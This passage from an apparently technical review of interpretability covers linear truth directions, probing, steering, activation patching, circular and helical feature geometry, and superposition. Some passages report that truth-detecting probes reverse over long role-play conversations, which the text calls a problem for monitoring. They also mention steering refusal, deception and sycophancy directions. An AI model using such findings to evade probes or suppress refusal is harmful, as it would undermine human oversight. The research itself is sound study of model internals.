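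The truth direction also depends on the kind of task and the prompt. It appears much later in the network for arithmetic such as "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48", and for statements that require counting cities in a list, than for simple facts. Asking the model to judge whether a statement is correct also changes the direction, and can help a probe transfer to other factual statements. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao et al., 2025) had reported good transfer across negation and other logical changes, but its negation test counted any AUROC above 0.5, which is chance level, as success, a low bar for a lie detector.

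### The same direction later in a conversation

These tests mostly used isolated statements. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied how a truth direction in Gemma 3 27B changes over a conversation. They paired yes/no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" with both answers and fitted a linear probe to separate the factual answers from the false ones. Then they told the model that it was "opposite day" and that it should answer every question wrongly. After a few examples, the probe classified false answers as factual and factual answers as false.

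This probe may only have detected which answer the model was supposed to give. Lampinen and colleagues therefore fitted another probe to questions both with and without the opposite-day prompt, so that its direction had to work in both cases. They tested it on two longer conversations, one in which a chatbot discusses its own consciousness and one in which it praises the power of chakras and finally calls itself a god. The probe's readings stayed roughly the same throughout for general science questions but reversed for questions about the topic of the conversation.

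The model's answers changed in the same way. Its accuracy on general questions fell only from 99% to 95% in both conversations. On questions about chakras it fell from 78% to 0%, and on questions about consciousness from 86% to 36% (the researchers count a denial of consciousness as the factual answer). Replaying the conversations was enough to produce these changes, even though Gemma had not written them. Science-fiction stories had much less effect, even one about a conscious language model. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the readings switched each time the speaker changed.

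Lampinen and colleagues think this pattern fits role-playing better than a change in the model's beliefs. If so, the direction might represent something like "correct for the current speaker". That would resemble OthelloGPT, which has a direction for whether a disc belongs to the player to move, but not for the disc's colour. Either interpretation is a problem for monitoring, because a probe fitted to short prompts can pass every test on such prompts and still classify false statements as factual twenty messages later. The effect was weaker in the 12B model and almost absent in the 4B model, so results on small models may overstate how stable truth directions are.

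### Steering

The Othello edits are unusually easy to score because the rules determine which moves should follow. With language models, researchers usually add a vector and check whether the text changes as intended. In 2023, Turner and colleagues used this method to shift sentiment from negative to positive and to make text less toxic, and Lee and colleagues list their results for four model families. The refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues, mentioned in the previous section, is another example. In 2025, Agarwal and colleagues reported both probing and steering results for refusal, truthfulness, sycophancy and three other traits in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 2 13B.

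Those studies start with a named property, whereas the Golden Gate Bridge feature came from a sparse autoencoder. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three sparse autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest had about 34 million directions, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. One direction responded to mentions and descriptions of the bridge, and also to pictures of it, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text. Steering with it shifted the model's answers toward the bridge. Templeton and colleagues report similar effects for more abstract features, including some for deception and sycophancy.

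This result is hard to explain unless the bridge has a direction that later layers use. Images played no part in finding the direction, so it can't be just a record of the words "Golden Gate". But Templeton and colleagues chose the features they discuss in detail for their clear interpretations. Their autoencoders also explain at least 65% of the variance in the activations, and the unexplained part leaves room for the remainder r that separates the weak version of the hypothesis from the strong one.

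The effect of a steering vector can depend on context too. Lampinen and colleagues found that the same intervention sometimes had opposite effects on the model's answers at different points in a conversation. A few successes with short prompts therefore don't establish what adding a vector will do in general.

### What probes and patches can miss

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) grades claims about features on a six-level scale and places a successful probe near the bottom. A probe can find information that the model doesn't use, and Alain and Bengio's untrained digit classifier showed that this information may not come from training. Newer controls show how much this varies.

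*Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) compares a trained network that designs molecules with the same network before training, when its weights are random. A probe for drug-likeness scores 0.586 on the trained network and 0.581 on the untrained one. Probes for molecular size and weight score slightly higher on the untrained network. In *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds* (2026), transformers trained on properties of permutations show a small gain from training. Linear probes for properties not used in training explain 22% of the variance in random networks, 21% after training on one property and 31% after training on eight.

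The gap between trained and untrained networks is wider in large language models. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) describes a search for readable features in the individual coordinates of Qwen 3.5 4B, Gemma 3 4B and Mistral 7B. The average AUROC is 0.76 to 0.84 for the trained models and 0.60 to 0.68 for copies with random weights. The random copies score above chance (0.5) because tokens with similar embeddings remain similar after passing through random weights, so the evidence that training produced a direction is the difference between the two scores. In the Othello study, the untrained network scored 37%, but guessing the most common state would have given 62%, so the low score probably reflects how the probe was fitted more than it reflects the network.

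Interventions can mislead in a less obvious way. In activation patching, researchers run a model on one text and replace some of its activations with those from another. If "The Colosseum is in" now continues with "Paris" after they insert activations from "The Eiffel Tower is in", the inserted part seems to carry the location. One can also patch a single direction v of length 1, which changes the activation vector x_B of the Colosseum text to

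x_B + (v · x_A − v · x_B) v

where x_A comes from the Eiffel Tower text. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that this can change the answer even when v is not a direction that the model uses.

Let the activations have two coordinates, with x_A = (1, 0) and x_B = (−1, 0), and suppose that later layers read only the second. The first coordinate distinguishes the texts but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is 0 for both texts. With v = (0.71, 0.71), the readings are 0.71 and −0.71, and the patched vector is

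(−1, 0) + 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71) = (0, 1)

The patch makes the second coordinate 1, which can change the answer even though neither text activates that coordinate. The model does not normally use this signal.

The hidden layer of a feed-forward block is particularly prone to this. Because it is typically four times as wide as the residual stream, at least three quarters of its dimensions cannot affect the block's output. Makelov and colleagues used an optimizer to search such a layer for a direction that would change which name a model predicts in a sentence. They found one that seemed to work, even though the layer hardly contributes to the task. They also found a direction for the same information in the residual stream. That direction held up under further checks, and they consider patches there less prone to the illusion. The Othello edits are fairly safe from this objection because they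 act on the residual stream and use directions fitted to the state of the board, not chosen for their effect on the output.

### Why would training produce directions?

A neuron's input is a weighted sum of the residual stream, so the neuron can read a feature in one step if the feature has a direction. Other formats take extra steps. For example, if a neuron in OthelloGPT needed the colour of a disc, other neurons would first have to combine the disc's owner with whose turn it is. Nanda and colleagues suggest this as one possible reason that features are linear, and Lee and colleagues call an earlier version of the idea largely speculative.

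In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) try to make the argument rigorous. Some parts of a transformer read the residual stream through a fixed matrix, including the final scoring of tokens and the step in which attention copies information between positions. Saurez et al. call a feature communicable if one of these parts recovers its value in every context. They prove that what that part reads about the feature then lies in the same subspace in every context. The result is correct, but it follows almost directly from the definition of "communicable". The theorem doesn't establish how many of a model's features are communicable, and a feed-forward block can also use features that aren't.

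The experiment by Saurez and colleagues is more informative. They trained a small transformer to divide numbers modulo 97 and replaced its linear output layer with a nonlinear one. The model reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%. In some training runs the model arranged the numbers in a regular circular pattern anyway, and in those runs the linear probe succeeded. Linear readability thus seems to be optional when the output layer does not require it. Saurez and colleagues take this as evidence that linearity comes from the architecture rather than the training process. But the main theory that attributes linearity to training also assumes a linear output layer, so the experiment does not decide between the two explanations.

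Jiang and colleagues proposed that theory. In their model, a set of yes/no concepts determines the next token, and a context settles some of these concepts and leaves others open. "The ruler of a kingdom is a", for example, settles royalty but not gender. Token probabilities again depend on x · u, where x is now the vector of a context. Their first result is that if the model has learned the same log-odds for a concept in all the contexts that leave it open, the differences between token vectors, such as "queen" minus "king" and "woman" minus "man", are parallel within the space spanned by those contexts' vectors. This condition on the log-odds is strict, and real text often violates it.

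The second result needs no such condition and rests on contexts that do settle the concept. Let Δ be the vector of "queen" minus that of "king", let x₁ be a context that requires a female word and x₀ one that requires a male word. The model has to make "king" nearly impossible after x₁ and "queen" nearly impossible after x₀. A simplified loss for this task is

L = exp(−Δ · x₁) + exp(Δ · x₀)

and each step of gradient descent changes Δ by a small multiple of

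exp(−Δ · x₁) x₁ − exp(Δ · x₀) x₀

The loss never reaches zero, so Δ keeps growing. All the growth is along x₁ and x₀, which are the same for every pair of words that differ in gender. Each pair also keeps the random difference it started with, but this becomes a smaller and smaller share of the total difference. If two such differences consist of a common part of length 1 and perpendicular random parts of length 1, their cosine is 0.5. Once the common part has grown to length 10, the cosine is 0.99, and in the limit it is 1. Under further assumptions about the starting point, the differences between contexts also become parallel to the differences between tokens.

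In simulations with three to seven concepts, the token differences for the same concept had average cosines of at least 0.97 with each other. The pattern also appeared with the optimizer Adam and, somewhat less clearly, with fewer dimensions than concepts. In Llama 2 7B, Jiang and colleagues computed the average difference between the activation vectors for French and Spanish passages. This average aligned more closely with the difference between French and Spanish tokens than with token differences for unrelated concepts, but the alignment was far weaker than in the simulations.

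The theory leaves out nearly all of the network. It gives each context its own vector, which training can move freely, whereas a transformer has to compute these vectors from the text with shared weights. The proof also treats one part of the training problem in isolation. The theory makes linear features at the output plausible, but it doesn't predict how linear they will be.

Yang and colleagues address that question in a small linear network with two features, the shape and colour of an object. Their measure is the cosine α between the step from circle to square among red objects and the same step among blue ones. Anything that depends on the combination of shape and colour makes these steps differ. Let ν be the strength of such combination effects relative to the effect of shape, measured once in the inputs and once in the targets. At the end of training,

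α = (1 − √(ν_input × ν_target)) / (1 + √(ν_input × ν_target))

If combination effects are as strong as shape in the inputs (ν = 1) but only 4% as strong in the targets, α is 0.8/1.2, or about 0.67. α reaches 1 only if the inputs or the targets have no combination effects. Separate labels for shape and colour have none, but the next word of a text often depends on combinations, so we should expect imperfect directions in language models.

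Yang and colleagues also prove that nonlinearities make directions less consistent. For example, suppose that changing an object's shape adds 2 to the input of each of two ReLU neurons. The inputs rise from (−1, −3) to (1, −1) for red objects and from (−3, −1) to (−1, 1) for blue ones. These steps are identical, so α is 1. After ReLU, the step is (1, 0) for red objects and (0, 1) for blue ones, so α is 0. They found signs of the same effect in Gemma 4, where removing the nonlinearity helped probes transfer to new conditions. A feature may therefore be easier to find in neurons' weighted sums than in their outputs.

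### Facts that often occur together

Neither theory says which features of a given model will be linear. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, looked for the answer in the training data. They studied relations between facts, such as the one between a country and its capital. A relation is linear in their sense if one matrix W and one constant vector c turn the activation vector s of any subject, taken from a middle layer, into the final activation vector from which the model predicts the object:

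o ≈ Ws + c

This claim is about a whole map, so it is stronger than the claim that a single yes/no feature has a direction. They estimated W by averaging, over eight examples per relation, how the model's output responds to small changes in s. To test the map, they used it to edit the activations for one subject so that the model would give the answer for another. For example, they edited the activations for Miles Davis so that the model would say he plays the guitar instead of the trumpet. The relation's causality score is the share of edits that succeed.

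They then counted how often the subjects and objects of each relation appear together in the roughly two trillion tokens used to train the OLMo models. This count had a correlation of 0.82 with the causality score, compared with 0.66 for the frequency of the subjects alone and 0.59 for the objects. Scores averaged above 0.9 once the pairs in a relation had occurred together about 1,000 times in OLMo 7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in OLMo 1B. It made little difference whether a model reached that number early or late in training.

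Models also know more frequent facts better, which could explain the correlation between frequency and linearity. Knowledge and linearity are hard to separate for most relations, because accuracy and causality differ by only 11 percentage points on average in the final model. One exception is the relation between stars and their constellations, whose pairs occur together only about 21 times on average. OLMo 7B answers 84% of these questions correctly when given a few examples, but the causality score is 44%. The model evidently knows most of the answers, yet a single linear map does not capture how it gets them. This is some of the best evidence that a model can use information without storing it in a format that linear methods detect, though another linear method might still detect it. Merullo and colleagues only observed frequencies. Showing that frequency causes linearity would require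 training models on data in which the same facts occur more or less often.

Co-occurrence may also explain truth directions. Lampinen and colleagues report that Ravfogel and colleagues (2025) found in synthetic experiments that such directions can form because statements tend to appear near others with the same truth value. A model that has learned this pattern would probably assign more probability to false statements after a series of them, which is consistent with what happens to the truth direction in the conversation about chakras.

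### The middle layers

As the previous section mentioned, the theorems concern the last layer, but the clearest directions usually lie around the middle of the network. Lee and colleagues collect the evidence for this. Probing and steering for sentiment work best in the middle layers and get worse towards the end. Probes for place and time stop getting more accurate about halfway through the network. In a 28-layer model, probing and steering for traits such as refusal and sycophancy work best at layer 15. Most of the known nonlinear representations, however, come from the last layer, where theory suggests there should be the fewest.

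Linear features may be found more often in middle layers partly because researchers look for them there. Templeton and colleagues, for example, searched only the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet because they expected abstract features there. But that can't explain the results of studies that compared all layers. Perhaps the last layers discard information that isn't needed to predict the next token, so a general feature like political perspective fades as the model prepares to output a particular word. Lee and colleagues cite an explanation of why middle layers provide better representations in general, but it doesn't explain why those representations should be more linear.

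The architectural argument of Saurez and colleagues applies to the middle layers, since attention reads from the stream at every depth, and the theory of Yang and colleagues also covers hidden layers. Neither predicts that linearity peaks halfway through the network and then declines.

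## Which features are not single directions?

Language models represent some features on a plane or a curve instead of along a single line. The best-studied examples are the days of the week and the months of the year, which repeat in a cycle.

### Days and months on a circle

If a model stores the days of the week on a circle, each day lies next to both of its neighbours, whereas on a line Sunday and Monday would lie at opposite ends. The circle takes two coordinates, (cos θ, sin θ), but it is not just two ordinary features, because it is irreducible. A feature is irreducible if no choice of axes splits it into parts that vary independently or into parts that are never active together (Engels, Michaud et al., 2024, *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*). Latitude and longitude are roughly independent, so a place on the map is reducible. The circle of days is irreducible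 because a day's position along any one axis leaves at most two possible positions along the other.

To find such features, they grouped the directions of a sparse autoencoder by the angles between them. They then rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and measured how hard these were to split into lower-dimensional features. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2 small, those for days, months and years of the 20th century all ranked in the top 28 on this measure, and each formed a circle. Days and months also formed circles in Mistral 7B.

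Engels and colleagues then tested whether the models use these circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". GPT-2 answered 8 of 49 questions about days correctly, about as many as by guessing, so the test can't show that it uses its circle. Mistral 7B got 31 right about days and 125 of 144 about months. Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143. In these two models, they replaced the starting day's point on the circle with another day's and set everything else in the activation vector to its average over the prompts. In the early layers, this shifted the answer nearly as much as replacing the whole vector. They also tried points inside and outside the circle in Mistral, and the answer followed the point's angle.

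The circle also represents times between the days. In Mistral, "very early on Tuesday" lies closer to Monday than "Tuesday" does, and "very late on Tuesday" lies closer to Wednesday. This suggests that the model represents time as a continuous quantity rather than as seven separate labels. But Engels and colleagues found few other interpretable multi-dimensional features, and they do not know whether few exist or their method misses them.

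### Numbers on a helix

Numbers have a size, but they also have a last digit, which repeats every ten steps. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found both in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They approximate the activation vector for a number a, up to a constant, as a linear function of nine coordinates, namely a itself and the pairs

cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

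A line combined with one circle gives a helix. Here four circles, with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, share one line. The numbers 37 and 47 have the same position on the first three circles but different positions on the line and the circle with period 100.

To test whether GPT-J uses this shape, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran it on addition problems with the wrong first number and inserted the helix's approximation of the activation vector for the right number. At the best layer, this raised the logit of the right answer by 7.21 on average. Inserting the true vector raised it by 8.34, an approximation from the first nine principal components (the directions of greatest variance) by 6.13, and one from a polynomial curve by 3.09. Removing the helix from the activations harmed addition about as much as removing the whole vector. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no comparable effect.

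GPT-J uses the helix for addition, but it seems to store more about numbers than the helix captures. On multiplication by 1.5, the helix scored 5.16 and the principal components scored 6.65. The helix also did worse than the principal components on integer division and simple equations.

The survey by Lee and colleagues lists the helix as a last-layer representation, but Kantamneni and Tegmark found it in the residual stream after the first layer. This weakens the pattern from the previous section, that most known nonlinear representations come from the last layer.

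### Position stored as size

The most serious counterexample comes from a different kind of network, the recurrent network, which reads a sequence one token at a time and updates a single state vector at every step. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained such networks to memorize up to nine tokens and repeat them in order. There were 30 possible tokens, and the state had between 48 and 1,024 dimensions.

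The smallest networks gave each token one direction, whatever its position, and stored the position in the length of the vector. In a simplified version, the first token has length 1, the second 0.4, the third 0.16 and so on. If b and c are the vectors of two tokens, the state for the sequence "b, c, c" is

h = b + 0.4c + 0.16c = b + 0.56c

The output layer picks the strongest token, b. The network then receives b as its next input and subtracts it, which leaves 0.56c. The strongest token is then c, and subtracting 0.4c leaves 0.16c for the last step. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network peels off one layer at a time.

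They tested it by editing the state so that the network would repeat a different sequence. One edit assumes that each position has its own linear subspace, and another assumes that each pair of neighbouring tokens has one. The onion edit subtracts the old token's vector and adds the new one's, both scaled for the position. The table shows the percentage of sequences that came out exactly as intended.

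| Edit | 48 dim. | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace for each position | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
| Subspace for each pair | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Onion | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |

The onion edit also works in the large networks, which do have a separate subspace for each position, so its success alone does not prove that a network uses an onion representation. The evidence is stronger in the small networks because both linear edits fail there. A linear probe recovered the whole sequence from their 64-dimensional state 1% of the time, while a probe that reads and removes the tokens one by one succeeded 97% of the time.

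Lack of space is one likely reason for the onion. Thirty tokens in nine positions would need 270 directions, and 64 dimensions can't hold that many without overlap. However, when Csordás and colleagues stopped feeding the network its own outputs, so that it could no longer peel the onion, networks of the same size learned a code that a linear probe decoded correctly 89% of the time. The format therefore depends on both the available space and how the network will read the state.

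An onion representation works only for tokens that the network needs in a fixed order, and Csordás and colleagues did not look for one in a transformer. They suspect that large language models are under similar pressure to save space, but this is still a conjecture.

### Why a feature might lie on a curve

Circles and helices are manifolds, which are curves or surfaces that look flat up close. A manifold can represent a continuous feature such as temperature. A single number, the position along the curve, specifies the feature's value, even though the curve may bend through many dimensions.

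The bend requires a second dimension, but it makes values in the middle easier to pick out. If cold, mild and hot lie in that order on a straight line, any linear probe's reading for mild falls between its readings for cold and hot, so no threshold separates mild from both. Suppose instead that cold is (1, 0), mild is (0.71, 0.71) and hot is (0, 1). A probe along (0.71, 0.71) then reads 0.71 for cold, 1 for mild and 0.71 for hot, so only mild exceeds a threshold of 0.9.

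A sparse autoencoder has trouble with such curves because it can only add its directions, not subtract them. Covering a whole circle takes at least three directions, and most points on the circle need two of them at once. With one direction for each day, only one needs to be active at a time. Training penalizes the number of active directions, so it favours seven separate day features over a compact description of the circle.

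In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) distinguish three ways a sparse autoencoder can represent a manifold. In compact capture, the same few directions describe every point on the manifold. In shattering, each direction covers only a small piece. In dilution, many overlapping directions cover pieces of different sizes. On artificial data with known manifolds, compact capture worked best when about four directions were active at a time. On a real language model, they mostly found dilution. Goodfire's summary, *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, gives temperature as an example. One direction responds to cold weather and another to extreme heat, but you can't tell from either one that cold and heat lie on the same curve.

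The pieces can look unrelated. In Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks*, one manifold arranges words by how well they rhyme with "-ore", from "door" through "car" to "wire". The autoencoder describes it with 23 directions, whose automatic labels include words beginning with "Hor", the word "correlation" and the sides of triangles, but none is about rhyme. Researchers can try to reassemble the manifold by looking for directions that are active together or that exclude each other. Engels and colleagues looked for similar angles between directions, but according to Bhalla and colleagues, this is not always enough.

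### Steering along the curve

If a feature lies on a curve, adding a multiple of a fixed vector takes the activations off the curve. Suppose the days of the week lie on a circle of radius 1 and we steer from Monday to Thursday in a straight line. The halfway point has the right direction, between Tuesday and Wednesday, but its length is only 0.22, so it carries a much weaker signal about the day than any of the seven points on the circle.

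Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of numbers drawn from a bell-shaped distribution. After about a hundred numbers, the model's predictions for the next one roughly matched the distribution, so one can treat them as its belief about the mean and the spread. As the mean went from 300 to 700 with the standard deviation fixed at 100, the activations traced a curve. Nine linear probes, one for each of nine means, identified the mean with 87% accuracy in the first layer and 99% in the last. But a probe that separates 300 from 350 works only for means close to those, because the activations change in a different direction further along the curve.

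Sarfati and colleagues then tried to shift the model's belief from a mean of 300 to a mean of 500. Moving the activations in a straight line towards their average for a mean of 700 brought the predicted mean to 500, but unintentionally raised the predicted spread well above 100. Moving along the curve kept the spread close to 100. Following the changing directions of the probes also preserved the spread, but only for means between 300 and about 500.

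The model itself does not always stay on this curve. When the numbers in a list switched from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, its predicted mean adapted quickly, but the spread first widened and took about 300 tokens to return to normal. Widening the spread is a sensible reaction to surprising data, so a wide spread is a fault of straight-line steering only if the aim is to change only the mean.

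Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, made the same comparison in Llama 3.1 8B for days, months, letters and ages. They averaged the activations for each answer, such as "Wednesday", and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. When they steered from Monday to Thursday along the curve, the most probable answer changed from Monday to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. When they steered along a straight line, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours. Near the middle of the straight path, unrelated tokens sometimes became more probable than any single day or month.

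Wurgaft and colleagues also compared distances between activations with distances between the model's output distributions, before any steering. The table gives the correlations.

| Distance between activations | Days | Months | Letters | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Along the curve | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Straight line | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.36 |

The curve predicts differences in the model's answers better than the straight line does, most clearly for ages. These figures make it less surprising that steering along the curve produces orderly answers, though they do not measure how well steering works.

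To steer along a manifold, however, researchers need labelled examples for every value along the way and have to know the order of the values. That is easy for weekdays but hard for truthfulness or refusal. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* accepts that a steering vector works when the concept lies on a straight line, so these results don't cast doubt on the earlier successes of linear steering.

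### Roles and regions

Curves are not the only alternative to a list of directions. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, point out that adding one vector for each token cannot distinguish the sequence 2, 7 from the sequence 7, 2. They propose that a network first binds each concept, the filler, to a role such as "first position" or "subject", and only then adds up the results:

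x = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …

The symbol ⊗ stands for the tensor product, which multiplies every coordinate of the filler by every coordinate of the role. Let the fillers for 2 and 7 be (1, 0) and (1, 1), and let the roles for first and second position be (1, 0) and (0, 1). Adding the fillers alone gives (2, 1) for either order, but adding the tensor products gives (1, 0, 1, 1) for the sequence 2, 7 and (1, 1, 1, 0) for the sequence 7, 2. A linear map then turns the resulting four numbers into the d coordinates of the activation vector.

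Zhang and McCoy fitted this formula to small recurrent networks that copy or reverse sequences. When they replaced the network's actual state with the formula's approximation, the networks still gave the right output 99.97% of the time, so the approximation contains what the networks use. For sentences like "the actor will see the chef", the formula explained over 90% of the variance in sentence-embedding models and over 60% in three large language models.

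The filler-role account also gives a sum of directions if we count "2 in first position" as a single feature with the representation vector f₂ ⊗ r₁. It adds that these vectors are related, because features with the same filler or the same role share a factor. A good fit supports this addition only if the fillers and roles have few coordinates. With enough coordinates, the linear map can give every filler-role pair its own arbitrary vector, so the two accounts make the same predictions.

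Other accounts start from regions of the activation space. With ReLU, each neuron divides the space into a part where it is active and a part where its output is zero. Together, the neurons divide the space into many flat-sided regions, called polytopes, and the layer is exactly linear within each one. The same step can therefore have different effects in different regions, as it did for the red and blue objects in the previous section.

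Engels and colleagues describe the polytope lens, which Black and colleagues proposed in 2022, as interpreting networks through these regions. On this view, a linear representation can be valid where the regions are sparse, because a step along a direction then crosses few boundaries. This picture is exact only for activation functions like ReLU. GELU has no sharp boundaries, and attention is not linear within any region. Lee and colleagues list another region-based account, centroid affinity, and give as examples handwritten digits in the vision model DINOv2 and the token "an" in GPT-2 Large.

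### Do multidimensional features save the hypothesis?

Chris Olah, a co-author of the 2022 paper on superposition, replied to Engels and colleagues in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). Olah concedes that the definition in that paper ran two claims together. One is that every feature is one-dimensional. The other is that features behave linearly, which means that the vectors of different features add up and that a feature's vector gets longer as the feature gets stronger. Olah considers only the second claim essential, and writes that without it interpretability research would be "back to the drawing board". The sum formula then becomes

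x = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + …

where each fᵢ is a short list of numbers instead of a single value, and the columns of the matrix Vᵢ are the directions that the feature occupies. Engels and colleagues propose the same formula and agree that their circles are linear in this sense.

The circle passes this test because two linear probes can read its coordinates, and replacing those coordinates changes the model's answer. It also meets the requirement about strength. In the autoencoder's reconstructions, the radius of the circle represents the strength of the day feature, so the points form a cone and each day keeps its direction as it gets stronger. The helix also fits the formula, with nine coordinates instead of two.

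Representing the months as a circle in a plane loses some of what made single directions useful. If January is at (1, 0), April at (0, 1), July at (−1, 0) and October at (0, −1), the step from January to April is (−1, 1). Adding that step to July gives (−2, 1) instead of October's (0, −1). "Three months later" is a rotation, and no single steering vector can produce it for every month. The individual coordinates also lose their meaning, because any other pair of perpendicular axes in the plane would describe the circle equally well. Interpreting a model one direction at a time, as researchers usually do with a sparse autoencoder, is therefore not enough.

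The onion meets only the first half of Olah's requirement. Its state is a sum with one term for each token and position, and the successful edit consists of adding a vector. However, the terms for "c in second position" and "c in first position" are 0.4c and c. Scaling up 0.4c turns it into c, so length stands for position and can't also stand for strength. A linear probe can't separate the two positions either. In the simplified code, the coordinate along c is 0 if c is absent, 0.4 if it is only in second position, 1 if only in first, and 1.4 if in both. A probe for "c in second position" would have to give a high reading for 0.4 and 1.4 but a low one for 0 and 1, which no weighted sum does.

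In the filler-role account, the onion's roles are single numbers. A linear probe can extract the filler for each role only if the role vectors are linearly independent, and two single numbers never are. A defender of the linear representation hypothesis could redefine the feature as the urgency of outputting c, which the output layer does read linearly. But then 0.56 would be one value of one feature, although it records two separate facts, that c comes second and that it comes third. Extra dimensions do not help, because several of the onion's features share one dimension.

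The reply also doesn't settle every curved case in language models. Sarfati and colleagues found that they could not reconstruct the activations for all combinations of mean and spread by adding a curve for the mean to a curve for the spread. This violates the requirement that features add up if mean and spread are two features, but the requirement doesn't apply if they are one two-dimensional feature. A defender who can choose the number of dimensions after seeing the data can always say they are one feature, and could even call the whole activation vector a single d-dimensional feature. So researchers would have to fix the list of features and the number of dimensions in advance.

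## How can a layer hold more features than it has dimensions?

A space with d dimensions has room for at most d mutually perpendicular directions. If a model gave each feature one of these directions, a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions could hold 4,096 features, and a linear probe could read each of them without interference. To store more features, the model has to let some directions overlap. This can still work, because the overlaps can be very small in high dimensions and only a few features are active on any one text.

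### Almost perpendicular directions

Garg and colleagues use a standard construction to show how many nearly perpendicular directions fit into d dimensions. Toss a coin for every coordinate of every vector, and set the coordinate to 1/√d or −1/√d. Each vector then has length 1, and the dot product of two vectors is the average of d random signs. The probability that this average differs from zero by more than μ is at most

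2 exp(−dμ²/2)

Since m vectors form fewer than m²/2 pairs, the probability that any pair overlaps by more than μ is below m² exp(−dμ²/2). This bound is at most 1 for every m up to exp(dμ²/4), so at least one outcome of the coin tosses gives m vectors with no such pair. For d = 4,096 and μ = 0.1, that is about 28,000 directions, all at angles between 84 and 96 degrees to one another. Doubling d squares the number, to about 780 million.

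The overlaps can't be arbitrarily small, though. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, cite a lower limit for any m vectors of length 1. However one arranges them, the largest overlap between two of them is at least

√((m − d) / (d(m − 1)))

which is close to 1/√d when m is much larger than d. In 4,096 dimensions, some pair among a million features must therefore overlap by almost 0.016, which is also the typical overlap of two random directions.

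Such overlaps cause larger errors when more features are active. Suppose a model stores 28,000 features along random directions in 4,096 dimensions, and all of them have the value 1. A probe along one of these directions picks up 27,999 unwanted terms of about 0.016 each. Their random signs make them partly cancel, but they still add up to about 0.016 × √28,000 ≈ 2.6, which is more than the value of 1 the probe should read. With only ten active features, the nine unwanted terms typically add up to 0.016 × 3 ≈ 0.05.

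Most features of text seem to be this rare. Elhage and colleagues (2022) note that most tokens neither refer to Martin Luther King nor belong to a clause describing music. Language models even store information about people with a modest public presence, including several of these researchers, who presumably come up less than once in a million tokens.

### Five features in two dimensions

The construction proves that there is room for extra features, but not that training makes use of it. Elhage and colleagues tested this on very small networks with artificial features, so that they knew exactly what there was to store. Each feature value zᵢ is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the m values into d dimensions and then tries to recover them:

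x = Az

ẑ = ReLU(Aᵀx + c)

The columns of A are the representation vectors a₁, …, aₘ. Because the second step uses the same matrix, each representation vector also serves as the feature's probe vector. Training adjusts A and the biases c to minimize the average of

I₁(z₁ − ẑ₁)² + … + Iₘ(zₘ − ẑₘ)²

where the importance Iᵢ determines how much an error in feature i counts.

A network with two dimensions and five features of different importance stores more of the features as sparsity increases. If all features are always active, it stores the two most important ones along perpendicular directions and ignores the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stores four features as two antipodal pairs, in which one vector is the negative of the other, and ignores the least important feature. At 90%, it stores all five, with their vectors pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Networks with 20 features in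 5 dimensions and 80 features in 20 dimensions behave similarly. The less important features start sharing dimensions first, and the most important ones follow as sparsity increases.

Without the ReLU, the network never does this. Elhage and colleagues adapt an earlier result on linear networks, according to which the loss then behaves like

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖aᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(aᵢ · aⱼ)²

The first sum gets smaller as the network stores more features at full length. The second grows with every overlap, whether positive or negative. Take two equally important features and a single dimension. Storing only one gives a loss of 1, because the other is not stored. Storing them as 1 and −1 gives a loss of 2. Shrinking both vectors to a length of 0.71 lowers the loss to 1, the same as storing only one feature. In general, storing more features than there are dimensions never improves a linear network's loss,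 and the network keeps the d most important ones.

With the ReLU, suppose that only feature i is active and has the value 1. The cost of its overlap with feature j is then

Iⱼ ReLU(aᵢ · aⱼ + cⱼ)²

A negative overlap causes no error, because the ReLU sets the negative reading to zero. A negative bias cⱼ can also cancel a small positive overlap. Both effects are guaranteed only when a single feature is active, which happens more often when features are sparser.

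### Two features in one dimension

Shi and colleagues work out the smallest case exactly. Let z₁ and z₂ be independent features that are 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and store them as an antipodal pair on a single line:

x = z₁ − z₂

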